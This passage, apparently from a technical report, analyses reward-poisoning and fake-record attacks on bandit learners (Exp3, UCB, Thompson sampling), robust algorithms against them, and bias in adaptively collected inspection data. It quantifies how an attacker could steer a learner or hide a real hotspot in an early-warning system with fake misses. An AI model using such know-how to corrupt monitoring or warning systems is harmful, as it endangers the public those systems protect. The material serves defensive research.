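where M is a constant that depends on the learner. For Exp3, α is 1/2. A learner with a smaller α is better at its job and also cheaper to mislead.

If the target's loss can reach the maximum, the attacker has to improve the target's reports slightly as well as make the other arms look worse. The bound on the total change to the reports then rises to the order of T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3. Ma and Zhou prove that, in some problems, any attack that works without knowing the algorithm must change the reports by a total of at least the order of T^α. That matches their first bound, but nobody knows whether the harder case requires T^(3/4).

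They also tested ExpRb, a version of Exp3 built to withstand a stated amount of corruption. The table shows how often each learner chose the target arm in a million rounds, averaged over ten runs. The other arm's true loss was always 0.

| Learner | Target's true loss is 0.5 | Target's true loss is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 without an attack | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 92.4% |
| ExpRb, prepared for a total change of 1,000 | 98.3% | 89.7% |
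| ExpRb, prepared for about 16,000 | 89.7% | 66.5% |
| ExpRb, prepared for about 250,000 | 63.2% | 50.7% |

In all six tests of ExpRb, the attacker changed the losses by more than the algorithm was set to withstand. Even in the least successful attack on the easier problem, the changes totalled 368,000, compared with the 250,000 that ExpRb was set to withstand. The tests therefore show that an attacker without a fixed budget can overwhelm the defence, but they do not contradict ExpRb's guarantee, which covers only attacks within the stated budget.

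### Adding fake records

Few real attackers can rewrite every report. A restaurant owner, for example, cannot change customers' ratings but can post new ratings from fake accounts. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) study this kind of attacker in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. The attacker can add fake records for any arm, including arms the learner did not choose, but cannot change genuine feedback. Each fake reward must lie within the valid range, and the learner treats the fake records like any others.

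The version of UCB they attack gives arm i an allowance of 3σ√(ln t / Nᵢ), where Nᵢ is the number of records for that arm, including the fakes. Suppose the fake records push the arm's average below a cautious estimate of the target's average by a margin of 3σδ₀. The arm's allowance grows with t and eventually closes this gap, but only when ln t reaches Nᵢδ₀². The learner therefore does not choose the arm again until about round

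e^(Nᵢδ₀²)

With δ₀ = 0.2 and 345 records, this is about round one million, and with twice as many records it is about round one trillion. The number of fake records needed for each arm therefore grows only as log T, and the bound is the same if the attacker can add only a few at a time. But the number rises steeply as the target's average gets closer to the lowest valid reward.

In the UCB simulation, the arms were ten films with yes/no ratings based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The attack made the learner choose the least popular film 99.68% of the time over a million records. When the simulation added the same fake records at random times, the learner chose that film only 0.02% of the time. Scattered errors are therefore much less dangerous than the same number of errors timed for when the learner is easiest to mislead.

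Zeng and colleagues prove a similar result for Thompson sampling, but it has little bearing on yes/no reports. With ten arms and a million rounds, their condition for the basic attack requires the target's average reward to be more than 8 above the lowest valid reward, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1.

The simulation also relies on fake rewards far outside the genuine range. Its ten arms had average rewards from 0.45 to 0.9 with little noise, and an average of 17.65 fake records in total made Thompson sampling choose the worst arm 99.99% of the time. That is about two fakes for each of the other nine arms, added after 14 genuine records per arm. Two fakes can pull an average of 0.9 below 0.45 only if their own average is below −2.7, far lower than any genuine reward in the test. The figure of fewer than 18 fake records therefore does not apply to a learner that accepts only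 hits and misses.

### Fake records planted before the start

A learner often starts from historical records, as in the Ohio library testing, where earlier test events were used to set the priors. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can add fake but valid records to this history but has no access once the learner is running. The attacker sees the genuine history and knows the algorithm and the horizon. They measure the attacker's effort by the number of fake records added.

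The attack has to last for the whole horizon, even though all later feedback is genuine. If the target's true average is well above the minimum, fake bad reports about its competitors are enough, and the cost is of the order of K log T. If the target's average is close to the minimum, its competitors cannot be made to look much worse than the target, so the attacker also has to make the target look better. For UCB, the cost is then approximately

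Tρ / R + (K − 1) × 9σ² ln T / ρ²

where ρ is the height above the minimum to which the attacker raises the target's average, and R is the range of valid rewards. The first term counts favourable records for the target. It grows with T because genuine reports gradually dilute the fakes. The second term counts unfavourable records for the K − 1 competitors, which reduce their allowances until they fall below ρ.

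A larger ρ increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the fake records go to the target. The total then grows as

T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3)

Zeng and colleagues prove that any attack on UCB that makes it choose such a target in every round needs at least this many records, apart from smaller terms. Any attack that achieves this minimum must put about two thirds of its records on the target. For Thompson sampling, they give an attack whose number of records grows at the same rate and is split in the same way, but they do not prove that it uses the fewest records possible.

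This seems to contradict Jun and colleagues' finding that promoting the target is inefficient. But their attacker could lower the other arms' rewards without limit, so it could always push them far enough below the target's.

The new attack was tested on MovieLens ratings, with a target film that 11 of 669 raters (1.6%) had liked. That is about the same as the hit rate in many inspection programmes. After deployment, both UCB and Thompson sampling chose this film in every round of every run.

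The attack needs many fake records, however. With the noise level used in the test, ten arms and a million rounds, the formulas give about 124,000 fake records for UCB and 161,000 for Thompson sampling. The genuine history in the test contained only 50 records, five per film, so an agency could hardly overlook such an addition. Fewer fakes would probably be enough against the beta posteriors used for rare hits, because those are narrower than the normal distributions in this version of Thompson sampling.

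### How realistic the attacks are

The attack sizes and success rates above come from proofs and simulations. The MovieLens tests used real ratings to set the arms' averages, but the feedback was simulated. The learners used every record unchecked, and most of the attackers knew things that an outsider would rarely know, such as the algorithm, the noise level or the exact horizon.

Zeng and colleagues cite researchers who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunding their purchases in return for five-star reviews. This is evidence that fake records are a realistic threat, but not that such reviews have misled a bandit learner or that the cost bounds hold outside a simulation.

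### Hiding a hotspot and inventing one

None of these experiments concerned early warning, so the points below about rare events are inferences from how the attacks worked. Fake misses can hide a hotspot, and they are hard to notice because most genuine reports are misses too. At a site with a true hit rate of 10%, ten inspections in a row find nothing 35% of the time.

Fake misses are a poor way to draw attention to a quiet site. To bring the average at a 10% site down to the rate r of the quiet site, an attacker needs about

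0.10 / r − 1

fake misses for every genuine report. That is 1 if the quiet site has a rate of 5%, 9 if it has a rate of 1%, and 99 if it has a rate of 0.1%. If the quiet site never has a hit, no number is enough. The attacker would also have to do this at every site that ranks above the quiet one.

Fake hits at the quiet site, B, are far more effective than fake misses at A. In the two-site example, one fake hit at B raises B's chance of being chosen next slightly more than ten fake misses at A do. It also raises the estimate for B to 13%, enough to trigger a false warning if the threshold is 10%.

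A false hit brings inspectors to the site, and their findings correct the estimate. If B's true rate is 5%, the expected estimate is back at 10% after 14 real inspections. False misses keep inspectors away, so the error at a hidden hotspot can last much longer. Hiding a real risk is therefore probably the more serious attack on a warning system.

The hotspot is much harder to hide if reports also arrive from places the learner did not choose, as residents' crime reports do. Zeng and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that these genuine reports dilute the fake ones. If genuine reports keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake records in proportion to T.

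## Versions of Thompson sampling built to withstand false feedback

The learners in these attacks treated every report as true. A learner can instead assume that some reports may be false, and keep visiting a site until false reports alone could not explain its poor results. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) applied this idea to Thompson sampling in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the true reward before changing the report. The attacker is limited only by the corruption budget C, which for yes/no findings is the number of reports it can reverse.

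### Replacing the posterior

Suppose inspectors have visited a site five times and reported a miss each time. If the reports are honest, a Beta(1,1) prior becomes Beta(1,6). If an attacker may have reversed up to two reports, the correct posterior could be Beta(1,6), Beta(2,5) or Beta(3,4), with means of 14%, 29% and 43%. The learner cannot combine these into one posterior because the probability that the attacker falsified each report is unknown.

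Xu and colleagues therefore use a pseudo-posterior, the most favourable distribution that the budget allows. Here that would be Beta(3,4). They work out the method for normal distributions and expect it to extend to others. Each round has three steps:

1. For every arm, draw a value from a normal distribution with mean (S + C̄)/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the learner has chosen the arm, S is the total reported reward and C̄ is the allowance for corruption.
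2. Choose the arm with the highest draw.
3. Add the reported reward to that arm's S and one to its n.

This is ordinary Thompson sampling with a normal prior when C̄ = 0. If C̄ is at least C, false reports cannot push the mean of an arm's distribution below the value that honest reports would give. An attacker can still make a poor arm look good, but the learner then visits it often, which shrinks the error.

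For example, suppose site A has had 19 visits with no reported hits, and site B has had 399 visits with 20 hits. The table shows how the allowance changes the next choice.

| Allowance | Centre of the draw for A | Centre of the draw for B | Chance that A is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.5% | 58% |
| 10 | 50% | 7.5% | 97% |

The allowance matters most at A because A has few observations. An allowance of 10 would add about 10 percentage points after 100 visits but only 1 after 1,000. A's chance is already high without an allowance because this version assumes much more noise than yes/no reports contain.

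### Known and unknown budgets

If the learner knows C, it sets C̄ = C. With N arms and T rounds, Xu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order

√(NT ln N) + NC̄ + N

The first term is the usual bound for Thompson sampling, and the second is the extra loss from protecting against false feedback. An arm whose average is Δ below the best keeps an undeserved advantage until C̄/n falls below Δ, which takes about C̄/Δ visits. Each visit loses Δ, so the total loss from that arm is about C̄, whatever the value of Δ.

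If C is unknown, the learner sets C̄ = √(T ln N / N). This makes the second term as large as the first, so the bound grows no faster than before. The guarantee covers any attack with a budget up to C̄. For larger budgets, the only bound is the trivial one, which allows a fixed loss in every round.

For ten sites and 1,000 inspections, this default allowance is about 15, which is a lot when hits are rare. Suppose one site has a hit rate of 10% and the other nine have 5%. Ignoring the random draws, a learner that balanced these allowances would give the best site about 14% of its visits, compared with 10% under simple rotation.

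### Weighting reports when contexts differ

In the contextual version, the expected reward is a linear function of d features, such as a site's size and age. A false report does most damage when its features are unlike those the learner has seen before, because few other observations can contradict it. Xu and colleagues therefore adapt an existing method and give each report the weight

w = min(1, γ/u)

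where u measures how little the learner knows about that combination of features, and γ sets the strength of the protection. With a known budget, γ = √d/C. If there is one feature, always equal to 1, and C = 10, the first report counts as only a tenth of a report. Later ones gain weight as data accumulate, and they count in full once the total weight reaches about 99.

Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

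d√(dT) + d√d C

When the budget is unknown, the learner sets γ = √d/√T, and the first term alone bounds the regret as long as C is at most √T. CW-OFUL, a UCB-type algorithm and the strongest comparable method, has a regret bound of order d√T + dC, which *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes as optimal. Xu and colleagues' bound is √d times larger, or about 2.2 times larger with five features.

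### Tests of the robust versions

The guarantees are far too loose to predict performance. The proof for the non-contextual version contains a constant of about 4 × 10²⁹, so Xu and colleagues ran simulations to see whether the algorithm works over realistic periods.

In the first set of experiments, the learner had five arms and 5,000 rounds, and the attacker had a budget of 25. Xu and colleagues used two attacks from earlier work by Jun and colleagues, repeated each experiment ten times and presented the results as charts. Under attack, the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling and UCB kept rising rapidly because both rarely chose the best arm. The robust version's regret rose slowly after some early exploration, whether or not it was given the attacker's budget. When it wasn't, its allowance was about 40, well above the actual budget of 25.

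The regret of the version that knew the budget C rose roughly in proportion to C. The version that did not know C performed well until C reached a threshold, after which its regret rose rapidly.

The contextual tests had five arms, five features, 5,000 rounds and a budget C of 200. Here too the robust version found the best arm almost every time after the early rounds, even though the guarantee for an unknown budget only covers budgets up to √5,000, or about 71. It did slightly worse than CW-OFUL when both were given C and considerably better when neither was, especially for large budgets.

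### Running several learners at different speeds

The earlier paper *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) protects a different kind of learner. It starts from an algorithm that rotates through the arms and permanently drops any arm whose confidence interval lies below another's. An attacker who falsifies the feedback in the first few rounds can make the unmodified algorithm drop the best arm.

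Widening every interval by C/n prevents this, but it adds regret proportional to C even if nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues avoid this added regret by running two copies of the learner with separate records. In each round, the slow copy chooses with probability 1/C, and the fast copy chooses otherwise. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

The slow copy receives few false reports because it rarely acts. If an attacker falsifies 100 rounds and the slow copy runs in 1% of rounds, it receives one false report on average. Lykouris and colleagues prove that it receives at most about six with 95% probability. This works because, in their model, the attacker has to act before the learner draws a choice, although the attacker knows the probability of each one.

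If C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies, or layers. Layer ℓ makes the choice with probability 2^(−ℓ), and an arm dropped by one layer is also dropped by all faster layers. Some layer is then slow enough for whatever corruption occurs. With K arms and gaps Δᵢ, regret is at most of order

KC × Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ

apart from logarithmic factors and the usual regret on clean data.

The slow layers can take very long to tell a better site from a worse one. To withstand 100 false reports, the learner needs layer 7, which acts once in 128 rounds. Distinguishing a 10% hit rate from a 5% one takes about 435 visits to each of the two sites, at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power. Layer 7 would need about 111,000 rounds to make those 870 visits.

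### Giving poor arms another chance

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the layers with a simpler algorithm, BARBAR, which never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length. After each epoch, it estimates the gap between each arm and the best, using only that epoch's data. In the next, it picks arms at random with probabilities proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². By the sixth epoch, an arm that seems 0.25 worse than the best still gets up to a sixty-fourth as many visits as the best arm.

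Because the algorithm discards old data, a burst of false reports has a limited effect on later epochs. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

KC + Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ

In the newer bound, corruption adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it, and this additive form has since become the standard benchmark for such algorithms. With ten arms, nine of them 0.05 below the best, and C = 30, the older expression gives 54,000 and the newer one 480. But the maximum possible regret over 10,000 rounds is 500, so even the newer bound is only slightly below the worst case here.

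BARBAR is also impractical for inspections in the form that Gupta and colleagues analyse. In this example, its first epoch gives every site more than 10,000 visits, so it lasts about 102,000 rounds, during which the learner picks sites uniformly at random. An agency would have to shorten the epochs drastically, and the proof would then no longer apply.

### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Suppose inspections would always find a hit at one of K sites and never at the others. An attacker who turns the hits into misses makes all the sites look alike, and the harm depends on when the attacker acts.

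An attacker who must act before the learner chooses uses one unit of budget every round. With a budget of C, the attacker can force the learner to guess among K sites for C rounds and lose (1 − 1/K)C hits on average. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two sites, where the loss is C/2.

An attacker who sees which site the learner chooses needs to falsify feedback only when that site is the good one, so the learner has to visit a site C + 1 times to rule it out. Even the most efficient search wastes (K − 1)(C + 1)/2 visits on average. With K = 10 sites and C = 30, the unavoidable loss is 27 hits against the first attacker and about 140 against the second.

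*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) cites a general proof that an attacker who sees the learner's choice can always force a loss of order dC, even when the d arms have nothing in common. Xu and colleagues' NC̄ term therefore has the best possible order when C̄ = C. Di and Gu's algorithm achieves the same order, apart from logarithmic factors, when the true rewards also change from round to round, but it must be given C. So must the robust method in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026).

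### Separating protection from extra exploration

A robust learner may do better under attack because it resists false reports or because it explores more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) test these explanations separately in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*. Their learner chooses among three actions that use two limited resources, much as inspections use staff hours and test kits. The attacker can falsify the rewards and the recorded resource use, but must act before the learner chooses.

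ROPD is a UCB-type learner. It scores each action by its estimated value minus the price of the resources it uses, plus an allowance for corruption. Wang and colleagues compared it with a version that protects only the reward estimates and one with no protection. In the main test, the learners had 20,000 rounds and the attacker falsified 1,000 opportunities to use one action. That amounts to a budget of 400 in a measure that counts both kinds of falsification.

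They also ran the protected versions on clean data with the same allowance. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best achievable reward, averaged over 20 runs. The clean figures were calculated from the reported regret under attack and increase in regret.

| Method | Clean data | Under attack | Increase due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPD | 0.180% | 1.333% | 1.153 points |
| Protection for rewards only | 0.270% | 1.383% | 1.113 points |
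| No protection | 0.756% | 2.008% | 1.252 points |

Under attack, ROPD's regret was 0.675 points lower than the unprotected learner's. It was already 0.576 points lower on clean data, which is 85% of that difference, so resistance to false reports accounts for only 0.099 points. The allowance helped even on clean data in this test, probably because the unprotected learner explored too little. A fairer comparison would have given that learner more exploration.

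In a second test, with 40,000 rounds and a budget of 240, ROPD again had the lowest regret when the attacker falsified only resource use, at 0.907% compared with 1.086% for the unprotected learner. But the attack raised ROPD's regret slightly more (by 0.554 percentage points) than the unprotected learner's (by 0.540).

Wang and colleagues tested Shared-Grid for cases where the attack budget is unknown. It considers allowances of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and shifts towards those whose recommendations work best. Over 80,000 rounds with a budget of 4,000, the attack raised Shared-Grid's regret by 1.313 points and the unprotected learner's by 2.574 points. However, finding a suitable allowance visibly increases regret even on clean data, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that Shared-Grid's total regret was lower.

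False resource records also caused harm that regret does not measure. In a separate test, under-reporting of resource use led the learner to exceed one resource limit by an average of 361 units, while its own records showed no overuse. Over-reporting made it stop early, by an average of up to 341 rounds.

### Choosing a budget for field reports

An allowance that is too small can fail completely. Suppose site A has a true hit rate of 10%, site B is known to have 5%, and an attacker hides every hit at A. With an allowance of 10, the centre of A's distribution falls to 5% after about 200 visits, when the attacker has hidden about 20 hits. An attacker who can hide more than that drives the learner towards B. One who can hide only 10 reaches that limit after about 100 visits, when the centre is still near 10%.

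Random audits could help an agency estimate how many reports are false, but a constant share of false reports soon exceeds what these methods can handle. BARBAR's regret stays of the same order as on clean data only while C is at most about √(T/K). With ten sites, that allows about 32 false reports in 10,000 (0.3%) or 316 in a million (0.03%). If a site has a real problem 10% of the time and the test misses half of those problems, 5% of its reports are false, so the agency would have to correct for the test's errors directly.

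The agency also has to consider who could falsify the reports. A corrupt inspector or site manager knows that an inspection has taken place, so the guarantees of Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues do not apply. Such an attacker could wait to falsify a report until the learner returns to a site that its fast layers have dropped, knowing that a slow layer must have chosen it. Di and Gu describe the same weakness in algorithms that use inverse propensity weighting, which magnifies false reports about rarely chosen arms. Xu and colleagues' method does cover this attacker.

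### Why low regret does not guarantee a warning

The pseudo-posterior works for choosing sites but not for estimating risk. In the two-site example, inspectors had 2 hits in 20 visits to A and 1 in 20 visits to B. If two misses at each site might be false, the pseudo-posteriors are Beta(5,17) and Beta(4,18), with means of 23% and 18%. Both exceed a 10% warning threshold, although the ordinary posterior mean for B is 9%. An agency should therefore base its warnings on a separate estimate.

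These methods also assume that each arm's true average reward stays constant or, when the learner uses contexts, that the relation between the reward and the features does. Lykouris and colleagues count temporary changes as corruption, for example when building work makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. A robust learner therefore treats a short outbreak as corruption to withstand, even though an early warning system is meant to detect it.

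Even a large outbreak adds little to total regret. If the hit rate at a quiet site rises to 20% for 30 rounds while the learner keeps visiting a site with a 10% rate, the learner loses 3 hits on average. It could miss a hundred such outbreaks and still meet a guarantee that limits regret to 300 hits.

The attacker could also hide the outbreak within any realistic limit on C. If the learner visits the site five times in those 30 rounds, it finds one hit on average, so the attacker usually has to falsify only one or two reports.

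Requiring a minimum number of visits to every site would reduce the risk of missing an outbreak, but a bound on regret does not enforce that minimum. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work on corruption for limiting regret without controlling how far the learner violates other constraints.

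## Estimating risk from data the learner chose to collect

A robust learner's inflated posterior does not reliably indicate the actual risk, so an agency needs a separate estimate for its warnings. The obvious estimate, the share of inspections at each site that found something, can mislead even when every report is true, because early results affect how many later results the learner collects.

### How honest records become biased

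Suppose a team inspects a site with a true hit rate of 50% and returns only if the first inspection finds something.

| First inspection | Second inspection | Probability | Recorded hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | None | 50% | 0% |
| Hit | Miss | 25% | 50% |
| Hit | Hit | 25% | 100% |

The expected recorded rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100%, or 37.5%. A second inspection can dilute a lucky first result, but the learner doesn't inspect again after an unlucky one, so the low estimate remains.

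Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) gave the general result in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*. If good results make a learner more likely to return to an option, that option's recorded average is too low on average. A short calculation shows why. As long as the learner decides on each visit before it sees the result, the expected number of hits at a site is the true rate θ times the expected number of visits. With n for the number of visits (at least one) and m for the recorded rate, it follows that

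E[m] − θ = −Cov(n, m) / E[n]

The covariance is positive if better records go with more visits, which is how a bandit learner is meant to work. In the example it is 0.1875 and the expected number of visits is 1.5, so the bias is −12.5 percentage points. If a team instead returns only after a miss, the bias changes sign and the expected recorded rate is 62.5%.

Abandoned sites account for most of the problem. Suppose a site has a 5% hit rate, and inspectors visit it 20 times, then make another 80 visits only if they have found at least one hit. In 36% of cases they find nothing and leave the site with a recorded rate of zero. The recorded rate averages 3.6% over all cases, below the true 5%. A zero at an abandoned site may therefore reflect bad luck, low risk or both. Twenty misses in a row are compatible with a hit rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

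Beta posteriors are less vulnerable to bias from the learner's choice of visits. If the sites' true rates follow the prior, the posterior means are right on average however the learner chose its visits, because those choices depended only on results the posterior already includes. With a Beta(1,19) prior, a site with 20 misses and no hits has an estimate of 2.5% instead of zero. If the prior is wrong, the estimates can still be biased.

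### Why ordinary intervals fail when sites are nearly equal

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The usual version, the Wald interval, is

m ± 1.96 s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the results. The standard justification treats n as fixed in advance. It still works in large samples if the learner is stable, which means that the number of visits to each site, divided by some fixed number, approaches 1 as the horizon grows. The statisticians Lai and Wei introduced this condition in 1982.

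Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, tested whether ordinary Thompson sampling meets this condition. They ran 10,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds with two arms and normal noise of standard deviation 1. When the arms' averages differed by 1, each arm received close to a predictable number of visits, about 18 for the worse arm. When the averages were equal, the first arm's share of visits looked like a random draw between 0 and 100%. The urn model of police patrols gave the same result for two identical districts that started with one ball each. At every confidence level, intervals for two equal arms contained the true value less often than they should have.

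A calculation in Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explains why more data do not help. Let W_A and W_B be the errors in the two averages, measured in standard errors. For two equally good arms, the probability that Thompson sampling chooses A next is

Φ(√(n_B/t) W_A − √(n_A/t) W_B)

where t is the total number of visits and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If both arms have had the same number of visits, A's average is one standard error too high and B's is one too low, the probability is 92%. It is 92% after a hundred rounds and still 92% after a million, because the errors shrink but the posteriors narrow at the same rate. The noise that distorts an arm's average thus also decides how much more data the arm gets, so a low average often goes uncorrected.

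Exact ties are rare, but sites with rates too close to distinguish from the data behave like tied sites. With hit rates around 5% and 1,000 rounds, differences of less than about one percentage point are probably too small to distinguish. An agency may therefore have its least reliable intervals in a quiet season, when all sites have similar low rates.

### Corrections after the data are in

Inverse propensity weighting removes the bias, and Eva's designers used it to evaluate their system. It cannot correct the estimate in the 50% example, because a team that never returns after a miss gives the second visit a propensity of zero. If the team returned after 10% of misses, the expected estimate would be 50% again, but the standard deviation of the second visit's contribution would be 1.58, compared with 0.5 if the team always returned. When propensities keep falling, a few heavily weighted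 reports can dominate the estimate, and its distribution may no longer be close to normal. Some methods therefore reduce the influence of rounds with very small propensities. This makes intervals more reliable but requires accurate records of every propensity.

Batch-wise inference suits a system like Eva, which fixed its allocation each morning. The day's results cannot influence the number of visits within a batch, so each batch is an ordinary sample. To test whether a site's rate is r, the analyst calculates how many standard errors each batch's average lies from r, adds these figures and divides by the square root of the number of batches. The result is approximately standard normal if r is correct. Every batch needs enough visits for the normal approximation to hold. Ten visits to a site with a 5% rate yield half a hit on average, which is far too few. Weighting batches equally also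 wastes data when they differ in size. For example, batches of 20 and 180 visits give the test about as much power as a single sample of 160.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each visit, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The learner can then abandon a site at any moment, however misleading its record looks, without invalidating the interval. Ordinary intervals do not allow this. If an analyst computes one after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 14%, not 5%. For noise with a known standard deviation σ, one confidence sequence is

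m ± σ √[(n + ρ) ln((n + ρ)/(0.05²ρ))] / n

where the analyst chooses ρ in advance. With ρ = 10, it is between 1.5 and 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary interval for anything from 20 to 1,000 visits. Matching the width of an ordinary interval based on 100 visits therefore takes about two and a half times as many. For yes/no results, the simplest guaranteed version sets σ to 0.5, the largest possible value, which is more than twice the true figure at a 5% hit rate. Newer methods adapt to the actual variance.

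### Changing how the learner explores

An agency can also prevent some of these problems while it collects the data, most simply by guaranteeing every site a minimum share of visits. With a 2% minimum over 1,000 rounds, each site gets at least about 20 visits, and no report needs a weight above 50. If a site's hit rate is 5 points below the best, 20 visits there produce on average one fewer hit than 20 visits to the best site. But a minimum does not make ordinary confidence intervals valid, because the shares of two equally good sites can still vary between 2% and 98%. The agency would still need weighting, batches or a confidence sequence.

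Stable Thompson sampling solves this by multiplying the variance of each arm's posterior by a factor γ > 1 before the learner makes its random draws. In the formula for two equal arms, this divides the expression inside Φ by √γ. With γ = 9.7, the value Halder and colleagues used for 10,000 rounds, the 92% in the example falls to 67%. Chance errors then have less influence on the next choice, and equally good arms end up with similar numbers of visits. The learner uses the widened posterior only to choose arms. The analyst computes the interval from the ordinary unweighted average and standard deviation.

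The proof applies to normal rewards and at most two equally good best arms. It requires γ to grow faster than ln ln T but more slowly than √(ln T). For 10,000 rounds, these expressions are 2.2 and 3.0, so the condition gives little guidance in practice. In 10,000 simulations of four arms with average rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, each arm's interval contained the true value about as often as it should at every confidence level from 75% to 99%.

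Yan and Zhong extend the proof to any number of tied arms and to noise that need not be normal. They also let γ grow as slowly as one likes. They do assume the same noise at every arm, which is not quite true of yes/no inspections at sites with different hit rates. An arm whose average is Δ below the best then receives about

2γ ln(T/γ) / Δ²

visits. In the four-arm simulation, this means about 540 visits to the third arm and 135 to the fourth, compared with 74 and 18 under ordinary Thompson sampling. By these formulas, total regret rises from 55 to about 405. Halder and colleagues call the cost modest because γ grows so slowly with the horizon, but over 10,000 rounds it amounts to a sevenfold increase.

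A smaller γ sacrifices less reward but makes confidence intervals less reliable. In 5,000 simulated runs with six arms, three of them tied for best, Yan and Zhong found that coverage could fall short when γ was small. Coverage was close to 95% when γ was (1 + ln ln T)², or about 10 for 10,000 rounds, and larger values brought little further improvement. They also prove that adding a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms with few visits, has the same stabilising effect.

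That bonus resembles the allowance in UCB, and earlier work has shown that several UCB algorithms are stable. Inverse propensity weighting cannot correct the data UCB collects, but because of this stability, the plain averages may need no correction in large samples. An agency with beta posteriors could imitate stable Thompson sampling by dividing α and β by γ before each draw, much as Eva scaled them down every morning. The proofs do not apply to that version, so the agency would have to check the coverage of its intervals by simulation.

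### Regularised bandits

*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) stabilises a different learner, the adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3. It expresses results as losses between 0 and 1, so an inspection agency would count a hit as 0 and a miss as 1. If pₐ is the probability of choosing arm a and μₐ is its average loss, the expected loss per round is Σ μₐpₐ. When two arms are equally good, every split between them gives the same expected loss, so minimising that loss does not favour any particular split.

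The remedy is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty for small probabilities. The learner tries to minimise

Σₐ μₐpₐ − λ Σₐ ln pₐ

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For two tied arms, the sum of −ln pₐ is 2.41 at a 90/10 split and 1.39 at an even split, so the learner now prefers the even split. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose an arm at random with the current probabilities and observe its loss.
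2. Estimate every arm's loss by inverse propensity weighting, and adjust the estimates for the penalty, which favours arms with low probabilities.
3. Lower the probabilities of arms with high adjusted estimates, raise the others, and keep every probability at or above a minimum ε.

Here stability means that each arm's average probability over the whole run, divided by a fixed target, approaches 1. The target for an arm whose average loss is Δₐ above the best is

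p*ₐ = max(ε, λ / (Δₐ + c))

where c makes the targets add up to 1. Halder and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for this learner: an arm's average, measured in standard errors from the truth, approaches a standard normal distribution. The ordinary interval is therefore valid in large samples, including for differences between arms.

They also bound the error of the normal approximation for any given horizon, but the bound is too loose to use. With three arms, a million rounds and their example settings, their bound on the learner's average probabilities allows them to differ from the targets by up to 770% on average, and the matching bound on the normal approximation is no more informative.

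### What regularisation costs

Halder and colleagues prove that a learner cannot be stable if its regret never exceeds a constant times √T, so a stable learner must accept some extra regret. They consider two arms that differ by an amount of order 1/√T, too little for the data to show reliably which is better. To keep regret that low, the learner must give the better arm most of the visits on average. Since it cannot reliably identify that arm, its choices must depend heavily on noise, and the number of visits to each arm varies widely from run to run.

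In the worst case, regularisation raises regret by a factor that grows only as a power of ln T. The increase is much larger when one site is clearly better. Suppose one of three sites has a hit rate of 10% and the others 5%. Over a million rounds with the same example settings, the target shares are 45%, 28% and 28%. The regularised learner loses about 27,700 hits, compared with 33,300 if it took the sites in turn and about 80 under ordinary Thompson sampling. Stable Thompson sampling loses far fewer hits here than the regularised learner because its regret still grows roughly in proportion to ln T.

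Short horizons are also a problem. The example settings include a minimum probability of (ln T)²/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With ten sites, the minimum cannot exceed 10%, and the formula doesn't fall to that level until T reaches about six million. An agency with fewer rounds would have to choose a lower minimum and test whether its intervals still worked.

The experiments used yes/no results, 100,000 rounds and 1,000 runs. With success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, coverage was close to the intended level across the range from 75% to 99%. With three identical arms at 0.7, each arm received close to a third of the visits, and the standardised errors looked normally distributed. But the paper gives the minimum probability in these runs as (ln T)³/√T, which comes to 4.8. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the description must contain a mistake. If the actual minimum was close to one third,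 the learner was sampling all three arms almost equally, and the test would show little about adaptive data.

### Intervals when some reports are false

The main reason to accept this cost is that regularised bandits can tolerate some false reports. In each round, Halder and colleagues let an adversary see the true losses and change them. The total change, counting the largest change to any arm in each round, may be at most KT^β, where K is the number of arms and β is below 1/2. The learner sets

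λ = ε = T^(β − 1/2) / √K

The minimum probability is higher with more corruption, so every arm gets more visits. As T grows, the false reports shift an arm's average by less and less relative to its standard error, and the ordinary interval becomes valid again. The agency must choose β in advance, and the regret bound rises to about T^(1/2 + β).

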